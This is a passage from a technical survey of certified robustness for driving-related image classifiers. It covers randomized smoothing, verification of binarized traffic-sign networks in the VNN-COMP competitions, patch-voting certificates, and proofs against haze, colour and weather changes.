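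On 500 ImageNet test images, TSS reached a certified accuracy of 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 40%, 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° and 26.4% for changes of scale of up to 30%. These were the first rigorous certificates of this kind on ImageNet. Smoothing clearly helped against the strongest brightness attacks, under which an ordinary network classified only 18.4% of images correctly. It made almost no difference under rotation attacks, where the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of images and the ordinary network on 37.0%. Under scaling attacks, the smoothed classifier was considerably less robust, with an accuracy of 36.4% against the ordinary network's 49.8%.

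### A learned stand-in for blur and pixelation

Zoom blur and pixelation don't compose exactly, and they lack a simple formula from which to derive an interpolation bound. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train an image-to-image network to imitate such transformations:

$$\tau(\theta, x) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_1$ encodes the strength $\theta$ of the blur, $F_2$ encodes the image, and $H$ turns the sum back into an image. Adding the two codes makes the transformation roughly additive inside the network. Extra noise at this inner layer deals with the part that is not additive. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_1$ on the blur strength and $\sigma_2$ at the inner layer. Suppose also that $F_1$ is linear, so that its code changes at a constant rate as the blur gets stronger. Ideally, the code that $F_2$ gives to the blurred image would change at the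 same rate. Let $D$ be the largest mismatch between the two rates at any strength of blur. The radius is then

$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + D^2/\sigma_2^2}}.$$

With no mismatch, $D$ would be zero and the formula would reduce to the usual one with $\sigma_1$.

The imitation is never perfect, so the radius for the real blur shrinks to $R(1 - A\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the imitation error and $A$ depends on the imitating network. Both $\varepsilon$ and $D$ must be worst-case values over the whole range of strengths. If they are only estimated from sampled strengths, a larger value at an unsampled strength could invalidate the certificate.

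Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in the comparison that Hao and colleagues published, was as follows:

| Transformation | Li and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Rotation of up to 10° | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| Scaling of up to 30% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| Pixelation | – | 45.3% |
| Zoom blur | – | 44.6% |
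| Rotational blur | – | 39.7% |
| Defocus blur | – | 25.0% |

The learned imitation extended smoothing to four new transformations but did slightly worse than TSS on rotation and scaling, for which TSS has a purpose-built bound. For defocus blur, the smoothed classifier got 25.5% of images right under attack, compared with a certified 25.0%. A better proof could therefore have raised the certified accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and the low accuracy was mainly due to the classifier.

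### Noise shaped by similar images

Both of these methods require the transformation to be specified in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) instead takes the directions of change from data. For each image, the method finds the 500 closest images in a data set, compared pixel by pixel, and calculates how these neighbours vary. It then adds noise with the same pattern of variation, strong in directions where the neighbours differ a lot and almost absent where they barely differ.

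Rescaling each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation makes the Gaussian noise isotropic, so the usual formula applies. In pixel space, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ in direction $j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the neighbours' variance in that direction.

The guarantee holds even if this simple image model is wrong, because the vote is stable inside the ellipsoid whatever its shape. The model determines whether the ellipsoid contains the changes that really happen. For that, there must be enough neighbours to reveal the directions of change, and they must lie close enough together for a flat ellipsoid to fit them. Using more neighbours means going further from the image, so these requirements conflict. In tests with strong noise, 128 and 1,000 neighbours generally gave worse results than numbers in between.

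Pixel distance must also reflect real similarity. Niazi and colleagues say this is more plausible for aligned portraits than for ordinary photographs, and road scenes look particularly hard. A stop sign moved 20 pixels to the left can be further from the original in pixel distance than a different sign in the same place. In addition, 500 neighbours span at most 499 of the 150,528 directions in a typical ImageNet-sized image. A sticker or a patch of mud unlike anything in the neighbours will almost certainly fall outside the ellipsoid.

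Another gap, more serious for a car, is that the proof keeps the original image's noise pattern fixed while the image changes. A car receives only the altered image and would have to find that image's neighbours, which gives a different noise pattern and so a different smoothed classifier. The certificate does not show that the two classifiers give the same prediction. Earlier work found that input-dependent noise can invalidate the guarantee unless the noise changes slowly from one image to the next.

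The main tests used 100 images and 100 noisy copies per certificate. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to detect smiles. With $\sigma = 1$, Niazi and colleagues certified 86% of images correctly, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, which had defaulted to answering "no smile". But ordinary noise at the same $\sigma$ is more than six times as large as theirs. When they reduced it to the same size, ordinary smoothing still certified only 47%, while equal noise in all of the neighbours' directions certified 82%. Most of the gain therefore came from restricting the noise to those directions, and matching the neighbours' variation more closely added only four percentage points.

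On CelebAMask-HQ, where a network labels each pixel of a face, the certified share of pixels at $\sigma = 0.5$ was 84%, compared with 27% for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, the certified share of images was 64%, compared with none, though the noise was added to a list of learned concepts, not the pixels. On RoCOCO, a test of matching pictures to captions, accuracy at $\sigma = 0.1$ fell by 17% instead of 94%. None of these datasets contain driving data. Certifying one CelebA image took 18 to 500 seconds, most of it spent finding the neighbours and calculating their variation.

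### Smoothing predicted paths

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to driving data, using a network that predicts other cars' movements. They consider another driver who moves in a slightly unusual way to mislead the network. Because the network predicts a path rather than a class, they average its predictions for 20 noisy versions of the other car's recorded movement instead of taking a vote. They add noise either to the car's positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. Noise in the control inputs is less likely to produce movements that no car could make.

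In recordings from German roundabouts, changes of up to 0.25 m in the other car's past path raised the average error of the Trajectron++ network from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Smoothing the control inputs during both training and use reduced this to 0.49 m, but roughly tripled the error without an attack, to 0.38 m. Smoothing worked better for a second network, ADAPT, on data from a driving simulator. It left the error without an attack at about 1.2 m and halved the error under a 1 m attack, from 2.95 m to 1.43 m. Schumann and colleagues measured these errors under one type of attack and did not compute certificates, so a different attack could cause larger errors. However, their smoothing used only 20 network calls per prediction, which is far easier to run in a moving car than the thousands that a certificate usually takes.

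## What has been certified for traffic-sign classifiers

Few formal results exist for traffic-sign classifiers, and on the main set of verification problems the tools have mostly found counterexamples. Yet signs ought to be easier to certify than most objects, because they come in standard shapes and colours and in far fewer types than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### The German sign images

Much of this research uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains 39,209 colour images for training and 12,630 for testing, in 43 classes. Each image shows a single sign, cropped from the scene. The images range from about 25 to about 250 pixels across, so researchers rescale them all to the fixed input size that a network needs.

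Ordinary classifiers do very well on these images. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. One started from Inception-v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and reached 99.0% accuracy, or about 126 errors on the test set. A smaller network without pretraining reached 97.4%.

### Networks with two-valued weights

A car's computer has limited memory and power, so some researchers use binarized networks, in which most weights and activations are either −1 or +1. Each such weight takes one bit instead of the usual 32. The product of two such values is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so if $a$ of $n$ pairs agree, their weighted sum is $2a - n$, which a chip can compute by comparing bits and counting matches.

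Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, turned three such sign classifiers into a set of verification problems. They trained all three on German signs and tested the two more accurate ones on Belgian and Chinese signs as well:

| Input size | Parameters | Storage (at 32 bits) | German | Belgian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 226 KiB (6,932) | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
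| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 114 KiB (3,533) | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 123 KiB (3,932) | 81.5% | – | – |

The first two networks have at most a few thousand non-binary parameters, in layers that rescale the values passing through them. The third has only binary parameters and is much less accurate.

The foreign results cover only the sign types that also exist in the German set, 23 in Belgium and 15 in China. Accuracy still falls by 7 to 15 percentage points. A proof about small changes to German test images would not protect against this loss, because Chinese signs differ from German ones by more than such small changes.

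### Why binarization makes proofs harder

A binarized unit computes a weighted sum and keeps only its sign. Where a ReLU bends at zero, the sign function jumps. Suppose a verifier has established that a unit's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A ReLU's output is then between 0 and 0.01, so even a crude bound does little harm. The sign function's output could be either −1 or +1. For an input $z$ in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the best sloping bounds are

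$$-1 + \frac{2z}{u} \;\le\; \mathrm{sign}(z) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{2z}{l}.$$

At $z = 0$ they are 2 apart, however narrow the interval is. The next layer sums many such values, so the bounds soon become useless unless the verifier splits a large number of units into cases.

Postovan and Erașcu add that the networks are hard to verify because they have up to 12,288 input values, the verifier must rule out 42 rival classes, and no weight is zero, so there are no connections to skip. Earlier methods for binarized networks did not cover these models. One translated networks into pure logic, but those networks had no convolutional layers, the usual layers for images, and classified only handwritten digits. Another, an extension of the SMT-based verifier Marabou, could not process binarized convolutions. Organisers and competitors told Postovan and Erașcu that no tool in the 2022 verification competition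 could handle the new problems.

### What the competition tools found

The benchmark uses three randomly chosen test images for each network. In each problem, every colour value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels out of 255, which makes 45 problems. A tool has 480 seconds per problem, so the full set takes at most six hours, the competition's limit.

The problems entered the competition in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and Ladner and colleagues give the results for the first and latest editions in this table:

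| Year | Proved robust | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 of 45 | 42 | Marabou 19, PyRAT 8 |
| 2025 | 0 of 45 | 43 | – |
| 2026 | 0 of 45 | 36 | Vibecheck 22, PyRAT 1 |

The instance results in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) show the same pattern. For each of the last 14 problems listed, one tool found a counterexample in about 8.5 seconds and the others had no result.

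The main reason for the lack of proofs is that most of these properties are false. In 2023, α,β-CROWN left only three of the 45 problems unsolved. Nine of the 45 allow a change of just one brightness level, so it must have found counterexamples for at least six of those nine. By the same reasoning, it found at least seven in 2025. No verifier could have certified these networks on those images. This fragility isn't very surprising, because Postovan and Erașcu had chosen the networks for accuracy and small size, and a sum close to zero can flip its sign after a tiny change.

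The random images may differ from year to year, so the fall from 43 counterexamples to 36 doesn't necessarily mean that the tools got worse. The nine problems left open in 2026 could be true properties that are too hard to prove or false ones with counterexamples the tools couldn't find.

Two details of the specification make the networks look slightly worse than they might be in a car. The problems treat brightness as continuous, so a counterexample may contain a value such as 14.3, which a camera with whole-number pixel values would never produce. A tie between two classes also counts as a violation, and ties are more likely in a fully binary network than in an ordinary one because its scores are whole numbers.

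Even the validity of a counterexample can be hard to agree on. In the draft results for 2023, which Postovan and Erașcu reproduce, NeuralSAT was credited with 31 counterexamples and received 4 penalties. In the final report, it received 35 penalties and no credit. The other three tools' penalised answers appear to have been accepted as valid, because their final counts equal their valid and penalised answers in the draft combined. Rounding could cause such disagreements, since an error of a billionth can flip a binarized unit from −1 to +1, but there may have been another cause here.

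### Proofs that hold some pixels fixed

Sign classifiers with ordinary weights also have positive results, though these guarantee less. Boumazouza and colleagues have a method for finding pixels that can vary together without changing the classification, and they applied it to a fully connected and a convolutional network trained on GTSRB. They allowed an $L_\infty$ change of 0.01, which is about two and a half brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their averages cover images for which the networks were not robust when every pixel could vary.

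For the convolutional network, holding an average of 322 pixels fixed provably prevented noise in the other pixels from changing the label. Finding these pixels took 7.4 seconds per image on a laptop-class processor, compared with 185 seconds for an earlier method, VERIX+, whose sets averaged 338 pixels. For the fully connected network, the sets averaged 333 pixels and took 5.3 seconds per image to find.

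For the fully connected network, a single quick round of the method left an average of 243 pixels fixed, fewer than after the later rounds, even though those rounds are supposed to shrink the set. The two averages may cover different images, which could explain the discrepancy.

If the fixed pixels lie mostly in the background, something is probably wrong with the training data. These proofs are weak protection against noise, because a real camera does not keep 322 chosen pixels free of noise.

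| Network | Norm and radius | Pixels that may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three binarized networks (Postovan and Erașcu) | $L_\infty$, 1 to 15 levels of 255 | All | No proofs in 2023, 2025 or 2026 |
| Fully connected (Boumazouza and colleagues) | $L_\infty$, 0.01 | All but about 333 | Label proved for each image |
| Convolutional (Boumazouza and colleagues) | $L_\infty$, 0.01 | All but about 322 | Label proved for each image |

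None of these figures is a certified accuracy for GTSRB, which would require running a verifier on a representative sample of test images with every pixel free to vary. The competition covers only nine combinations of network and image, and the second study's averages leave out the images that were robust to begin with. The results therefore don't show that ordinary networks are more robust than binarized ones. Nor can one carry over the certified accuracies for CIFAR-10, since sign images have different classes and the networks had different training. (Other work has certified sign classifiers against haze and blur.)

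### What testing found outside the $L_p$ ball

Berghoff and colleagues tested their two classifiers rather than formally verifying them, arguing that formal methods did not yet scale to networks of this quality and covered too few kinds of image change. For each kind of change, they searched for an altered version of each image that the network misclassified. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified images for which the search found no such version. The search can miss failures, so the true share may be lower.

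Both networks scored at least 93.9% under random noise, rotation, and image-wide changes in brightness or hue. Under $L_\infty$ changes chosen to cause errors, the smaller network scored only about 50% and the more accurate one almost zero. Because a network can fail nearly every $L_\infty$ test and still handle ordinary lighting changes well, low certified accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes is poor evidence that a classifier will fail on the road.

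Even a high score would not be good evidence of safety, because several realistic changes lie far outside any small $L_p$ ball. Both networks were much more fragile when the tests let some parts of the image become brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections and uneven sunlight. Stickers of varying size, position and angle produced scores that the paper calls "very low indeed". Individual failures also revealed weak spots in direct sunlight and in very dark images.

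Some images passed separate tests for shifting and rescaling but failed when the two changes could occur together. The score was 94.7% for shifting and 93.0% for rescaling. Since 5.3% of images failed the first test and 7.0% failed the second, at least 87.7% passed both. Only 85.5% passed the combined test, so at least 2% of images failed only under the combination. The same can happen with certificates, so separate proofs for shifting and rescaling do not prove that a classifier withstands both together.

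Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources and expected car makers' models to be more robust. The networks' scores are best used to identify which changes are dangerous, not to estimate how robust the models in cars on sale are.

### Stickers, and certificates against patches

Researchers have repeatedly shown that stickers and printed patches can make classifiers misread signs. Yan and Yin list sign recognition among the driving tasks that such alterations threaten. Stickers on signs are common in many cities and are not always malicious. The vehicle may still behave correctly when its perception fails. In the simulated braking tests with altered stop signs, the car still stopped even though the detector missed the sign most of the time.

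The usual certificates help little against stickers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels and can have any colour can move the image an $L_2$ distance of up to $\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7$, about 15 times the radius of 0.58 in the smoothing example. It can also change a pixel by the full range, so the $L_\infty$ distance can be as large as 1.

A patch certificate limits where the image changes instead of how much. One design uses a classifier that sees only a narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, and takes a vote over all strips. If each strip is $s$ pixels wide and one starts at every column (wrapping round at the right-hand edge), a patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most

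$$\Delta = m + s - 1$$

of them. The strips it doesn't touch contain exactly the same pixels as before, so their votes cannot change. At worst, the patch moves $\Delta$ votes from the winner to its nearest rival. The result is certain to stay the same if the winner leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes.

For example, a crop 48 pixels wide with strips 4 pixels wide gives 48 votes. If "stop" gets 33 votes, "yield" gets 9 and other classes share the remaining 6, "stop" leads by 24. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips, so in the worst case "stop" still wins by 25 votes to 17. "Stop" also wins against any patch up to 8 pixels wide, a sixth of the width of the crop, but a patch 9 pixels wide could tie the vote. The patch can have any height and colour and be anywhere in the image. Because the software rescales each crop to the same size, a given sticker covers roughly the same share of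 it at any distance.

The guarantee applies to a single patch. Two separate stickers, each 5 pixels wide, could touch 16 strips and reduce the lead by 32 votes, which is more than the lead "stop" has in this example. As with smoothing, the car would have to run the voting classifier, not the original network.

The main drawback of this design is lower accuracy. A strip 4 pixels wide shows a twelfth of the sign, which is not enough to identify some signs. The speed limits 30 and 80 differ only in their first digit, so a strip through the zero can't distinguish them. The sign types that look most alike, such as different speed limits, are therefore likely to have the smallest leads and the weakest certificates. Wider strips would help the classifier, but each patch would then touch more of them.

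### From the camera frame to the cropped sign

All these results begin with an image already cropped around a sign. Postovan and Erașcu divide sign recognition into drawing a box around the sign and classifying what is inside it, and they study only the classification. If the detector doesn't find the sign, the classifier never runs, so its certificate is irrelevant.

Even when the detector finds a sign, its crop may differ from the one the verifier examined. If the box is fixed and rescaling replaces groups of pixels with weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one, $L_\infty$ noise of up to $\varepsilon$ in the camera image is still at most $\varepsilon$ in a reduced crop. But noise can also move the box. A box that is slightly too large or off-centre shifts and rescales the sign, the same two changes that reduced the score to 85.5% in the tests by Berghoff and colleagues.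 A proof of the whole process would have to bound the error of the box and then certify every crop within that bound.

Verifiers can already prove some properties of small detectors. The simplified YOLO detector that Ladner and colleagues describe predicts 845 boxes for each image, and a proof shows that at least one of them still identifies the object. Another box could nevertheless report an object that isn't there, so a vehicle using such a detector for signs could brake for a nonexistent stop sign.

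Another set of problems, cctsdb-yolo, is named after a Chinese data set for detecting traffic signs. In 2026, four tools solved all 39 of its problems, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for the other 28. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the set by the time of their report, so it is hard to judge how significant the 11 proofs are.

Tracking a sign over several frames can make certificates more useful, because they need not cover every frame. If the software takes a majority vote over five frames and the classifier is certain to be right on three, the vote is right whatever happens in the other two. This guarantee requires the software to recognise that all five crops show the same sign. Errors caused by a sticker or low sun also persist from frame to frame, so a classifier that fails on 10% of frames overall may fail on every frame of one sign.

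Comparing the camera's result with a map of the signs along the road could catch some errors. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the car can slow down anyway. But maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary signs, so the software needs a rule for which source to use when, for example, the camera reads a limit of 50 and the map gives 80. A proof that the label "50" is stable under pixel noise does not show whether the sign applies to the car's lane or to the exit beside it.

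## Certifying against changes in light, weather and occlusion

The sign classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues tested failed under tiny $L_\infty$ changes but performed well under image-wide brightness changes. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a classifier's margin is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.5. If a change in light shifts both pixels by the same amount, up to 0.1 either way, the margin stays at 0.1. If each pixel can shift by up to 0.1 independently, the margin can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so no verifier can certify the label.

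Brightness changes, fog and a branch in front of a sign are semantic perturbations, which correspond to something in the world and alter many pixels together. A brightness change has one degree of freedom, while an $L_\infty$ ball around a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072. A ball large enough to include a moderate brightness change therefore consists almost entirely of noise that no change of light would produce. *SeFaR* (2026), a testing method, defines robustness to semantic perturbations over all possible inputs, but the proofs below each cover only one image.

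If a perturbation set leaves out real images, the certificate can be misleading, because the network may still fail on the road on an image that the proof didn't cover. Including impossible images doesn't make a certificate misleading, but it can make one harder to get. If the network fails on one of those images, the verifier cannot prove the property, even if it holds for every real image.

### Adding the change to the network

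One way to avoid impossible images is to describe the change by a formula and let the verifier vary only its parameters. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, do this with a method called Semantify-NN. They write the change as a few extra network layers and put these in front of the classifier. For brightness $\epsilon_b$ and contrast $\epsilon_c$, each pixel value $x$ becomes

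$$\min(\max(v, 0), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1), \qquad v = (1+\epsilon_c)\,x + \epsilon_b.$$

The image is fixed, so $v$ is a weighted sum of the two parameters, and the two ReLUs clip it to the range from 0 to 1. A verifier can process this step like any other layer. The joined network has two inputs instead of thousands, and existing tools can bound its output.

Hue takes more work. Mohapatra and colleagues measure it on a colour wheel from 0 to 6, on which red is 0, green is 2 and blue is 4. As the hue $h$ changes, the red part of a pixel follows

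$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-5),$$

scaled and shifted to suit the pixel's lightness and saturation. This function is 1 up to $h = 1$, falls to 0 at $h = 2$, stays there until $h = 4$ and is back at 1 from $h = 5$.

A verifier encloses this curve between straight lines. For hues from 0 to 2, the best line below it falls from 1 to 0. At $h = 1$ the line gives 0.5, although the true value is 1. If the verifier splits the range at 1, the curve is straight on each half and the error disappears. The curves for pixels of other colours bend at other points, but Mohapatra and colleagues found that splitting the range into a few parts was enough for tight results on colour changes. The label is guaranteed over the whole range if the verifier proves it for every part.

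Splitting the range also helps keep out impossible images. If a linear lower bound on the margin is positive for two images, it is positive for every weighted average of them. Mohapatra and colleagues use this to prove that a successful single pass of a verifier based on such bounds also certifies all averages of the altered images. Pure red and its opposite, cyan, average to grey, so a single pass over the full colour wheel would have to certify a greyed sign that no hue shift produces. Over a narrower range of hues, the averages stay closer to images that a hue shift can produce.

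The table below gives the average certified changes for a fully connected sign classifier with 94% to 95% accuracy. The first column of results comes from a pixel-noise verifier that gives each pixel its own limit.

| Change | Pixel noise | Added layers | Added layers and splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
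| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The values in the last two columns are close, so a better verifier could add little. However, for each of 200 images, the tests compared the correct class with only one randomly chosen alternative. Requiring the correct class to score higher than all 42 alternatives could lower the averages but not raise them.

The hue result is also less relevant to driving than its size suggests. A shift of 139° turns a red sign green, which weather doesn't do. Yellow street lighting weakens the blue in every pixel, which is not a rotation of the colour wheel, so the hue certificate does not cover it.

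### Haze, contrast and blur on speed signs

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, chose changes that a camera on a road would meet. Their formula for haze mixes each pixel $x$ with a haze colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.6$, each pixel keeps 40% of its original value, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the image is a single colour. The haze is equally thick everywhere. This is reasonable for a sign, because its parts are all about equally far from the camera, but less reasonable for the trees behind it.

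The contrast change maps each pixel value $x$ to $(x - 0.5\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. This makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker, so it does not cover the washed-out images that a camera produces in flat light. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights from a Gaussian curve that widens as $\epsilon$ grows.

The formal proofs, which used the verifier Marabou, covered only haze. Contrast and blur were only tested, though a verifier for ReLU networks could also have handled contrast. With $t = 1/(1-\epsilon)$, the unclipped value is $0.5 + t(x - 0.5)$, which is linear in $t$. Blur is harder because its weights follow a curve, so the verifier would have to enclose them between lines, as it does with hue.

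The networks classify seven speed limits from German sign images of 32 by 32 pixels. Paterson and colleagues trained six and ran the proofs on the two smallest, 1A and 1B, with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%. For 30 images of one speed limit, they computed the lowest haze level and the smallest $L_\infty$ change that altered the label. They list six of these images:

| Image | $L_\infty$, 1A | $L_\infty$, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
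|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On image 4, pixel noise of half a brightness level out of 255 is enough to make network 1A misclassify the sign, yet the network still classifies it correctly through haze that hides 60% of it. The two measures can also rank networks differently. On images 4 and 52, network 1B withstands more pixel noise than 1A but less haze. An engineer who used $L_\infty$ (pixel-noise) certificates to choose a network for a foggy region could easily pick the one that handles haze worse.

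The two most accurate networks, both convolutional, with accuracies of 98.8% and 98.4%, were tested but not certified. The first did better on clear images and in light haze, but the second did better above a haze level of about 0.7. Haze barely seemed to affect either network on signs for one speed limit, because both assign that limit to a plain block of haze colour and so give the "correct" label even when no sign is visible. A certificate up to $\epsilon = 1$ would be true but useless for such images. The engineer has to end the range where a person could no longer read the sign.

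For all 30 sign images, testing and proof gave the same haze level for each network. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, however, the test reported a first failure at 0.365, while Marabou found one at 0.072. The network was also wrong at 0.10 and 0.15, but right at 0.18 and 0.20. The test missed these errors because it uses a binary search, which never checks levels below 0.25 after finding an error at 0.5 and none at 0.25.

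### Weighted averages of images

Some changes have no convenient formula, but an engineer can still produce examples of them. The convex hull of the original image $X_0$ and $n$ altered versions contains all their weighted averages:

$$\mathcal{X} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i X_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

The verifier can treat the weights as inputs, so the set has at most $n$ degrees of freedom.

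Let $X_1 = X_0 + b$ be a copy in which every pixel value is higher by $b$. Any smaller increase $sb$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, is then a weighted average:

$$X_0 + sb = (1-s)\,X_0 + s\,X_1.$$

A darker copy covers decreases in brightness. The same argument works for contrast if $X_1 = (1+c)X_0$. In both cases, the hull contains exactly the full range of changes.

The hull is no longer exact once pixels saturate. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and a pixel starts at 0.9. The pixel stops at 1 in the brighter copy, so halfway between the two images it is 0.95, whereas a real brightness increase of 0.1 would take it to 1. The hull therefore misses the real image, by at most $b/4$ in any pixel. Allowing pixel noise of up to $b/4$ around the hull would cover the difference. For the largest brightness change that Luo and colleagues verify for their aircraft pose estimator, two levels out of 255, half a level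 of noise would be enough.

The convex hull of a brighter, a darker, a higher-contrast and a lower-contrast copy of an image does not contain the image with both the full brightness increase and the full contrast increase, so covering combined changes requires images that combine the extremes. If no pixel saturates, the hull of four such images, one for each pairing of a brightness extreme with a contrast extreme, covers every pair of settings in the range.

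The hull works worst for occlusion. For example, a black object one pixel wide might cover the left or right pixel of a row of three white pixels, $(1, 1, 1)$, giving the corner images $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The hull includes their average, $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, which shows two half-transparent objects instead of one solid object. It leaves out $(1, 0, 1)$, where the object covers the middle pixel, because that pixel is white in every corner image and therefore in every average of them.

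Luo and colleagues pasted cut-outs of people and vehicles, drawn from a set of 40, onto aircraft images, one per altered image, and built each hull from two to four altered images. A proof over such a hull covers those few placements and their faded versions, but not the same vehicle a metre further on.

Mohapatra and colleagues test every position the patch could take. A 3 by 3 patch fits into a 32 by 32 image in 900 places, so running the network 900 times checks them all without any relaxation. Their check of a traffic-sign network took 0.14 seconds on average, and the patch size at the limit of the network's robustness averaged only 2.7 pixels. This method works only when the patch's appearance is known, because a patch that can have any colours has far too many versions to try. The voting classifiers for stickers are more useful in that case.

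### Photographs, simulators and generated images

How well a convex hull represents real conditions depends on the images at its corners. Photographs show conditions that actually occurred, and for lighting, their averages can be realistic too. Light from different sources adds, so if pixel values are proportional to the light reaching the sensor, averaging photographs taken under different lamps shows the scene with all those lamps on but dimmed. This holds only approximately for most cameras, because they apply a nonlinear curve before saving the image. Shadows that move with the sun behave like the object in the three-pixel row, since averaging morning and afternoon photographs gives two faint shadows instead of the single shadow seen at noon.

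Photographs taken in different weather on separate drives also differ in viewpoint. This is one reason *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) uses simulator images to study steering in fog, at night and under low sun. A simulator can change only the weather while keeping the camera and every object fixed. *FogDrive* (2026), for example, provides about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear air and at three fog densities.

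Even when the clear and foggy images are perfectly aligned, their convex hull can miss the images at intermediate fog densities. In the usual fog formula, Koschmieder's law, an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast, where $\beta$ is the fog density. In dense fog with $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, objects at 20 m and 100 m keep 55% and 5% of their contrast. At half that density they keep 74% and 22%. An average of the clear and dense images that gives the near object its correct 74% gives the far one 45%, about twice what it should have. The hull therefore contains an easier image than the real one, and a network could pass the proof but miss a distant car. Adding the half-density image as a third corner would fix this case and narrow the gap at other densities.

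Generated images need no simulator, but it is harder to know what else has changed besides the light or weather. *HG-Lane* (2026) turns ordinary lane photographs into snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes for training. On 200 real photographs for each condition, training on these scenes raised a lane detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 22 to 60 at night but only from 75 to 78 in rain. The generated images are realistic enough to learn from, but a hull also needs them to line up with the originals. If the generator redraws a lane marking slightly to one side, every average of the original and generated images shows two markings.

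### Generators inside the proof

Instead of supplying corner images, a generative model can define the whole set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a network $g$ on pairs of images, one an altered version of the other. A short list of numbers $z$ controls the alteration, and the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

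Unlike a hull, this set can curve, so it could in principle move an object without making it transparent. To measure how close the set comes to real images, Wong and Kolter search for the $z$ that best reproduces a real altered image and report the remaining error. It was 0.006 for photographs of rooms and other scenes under changing light. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, as their definition suggests, the typical pixel is wrong by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. Real images therefore lie near the set but outside it, at a distance many times larger than the pixel noise that fooled the speed-sign networks. They are unlikely to differ from the set in the most harmful direction, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

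Wong and Kolter certified their classifiers with sampled noise. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) join the generator to the classifier and bound the two together, which gives a deterministic proof. Generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that a single pair of lines encloses only loosely. Their verifier starts with loose bounds. When it finds a counterexample that the real network could not produce, it tightens the bounds around that point and tries again.

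They took the first 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for each change and allowed 20 minutes per proof. The number certified fell as the permitted size $\delta$ of $z$ grew:

| Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

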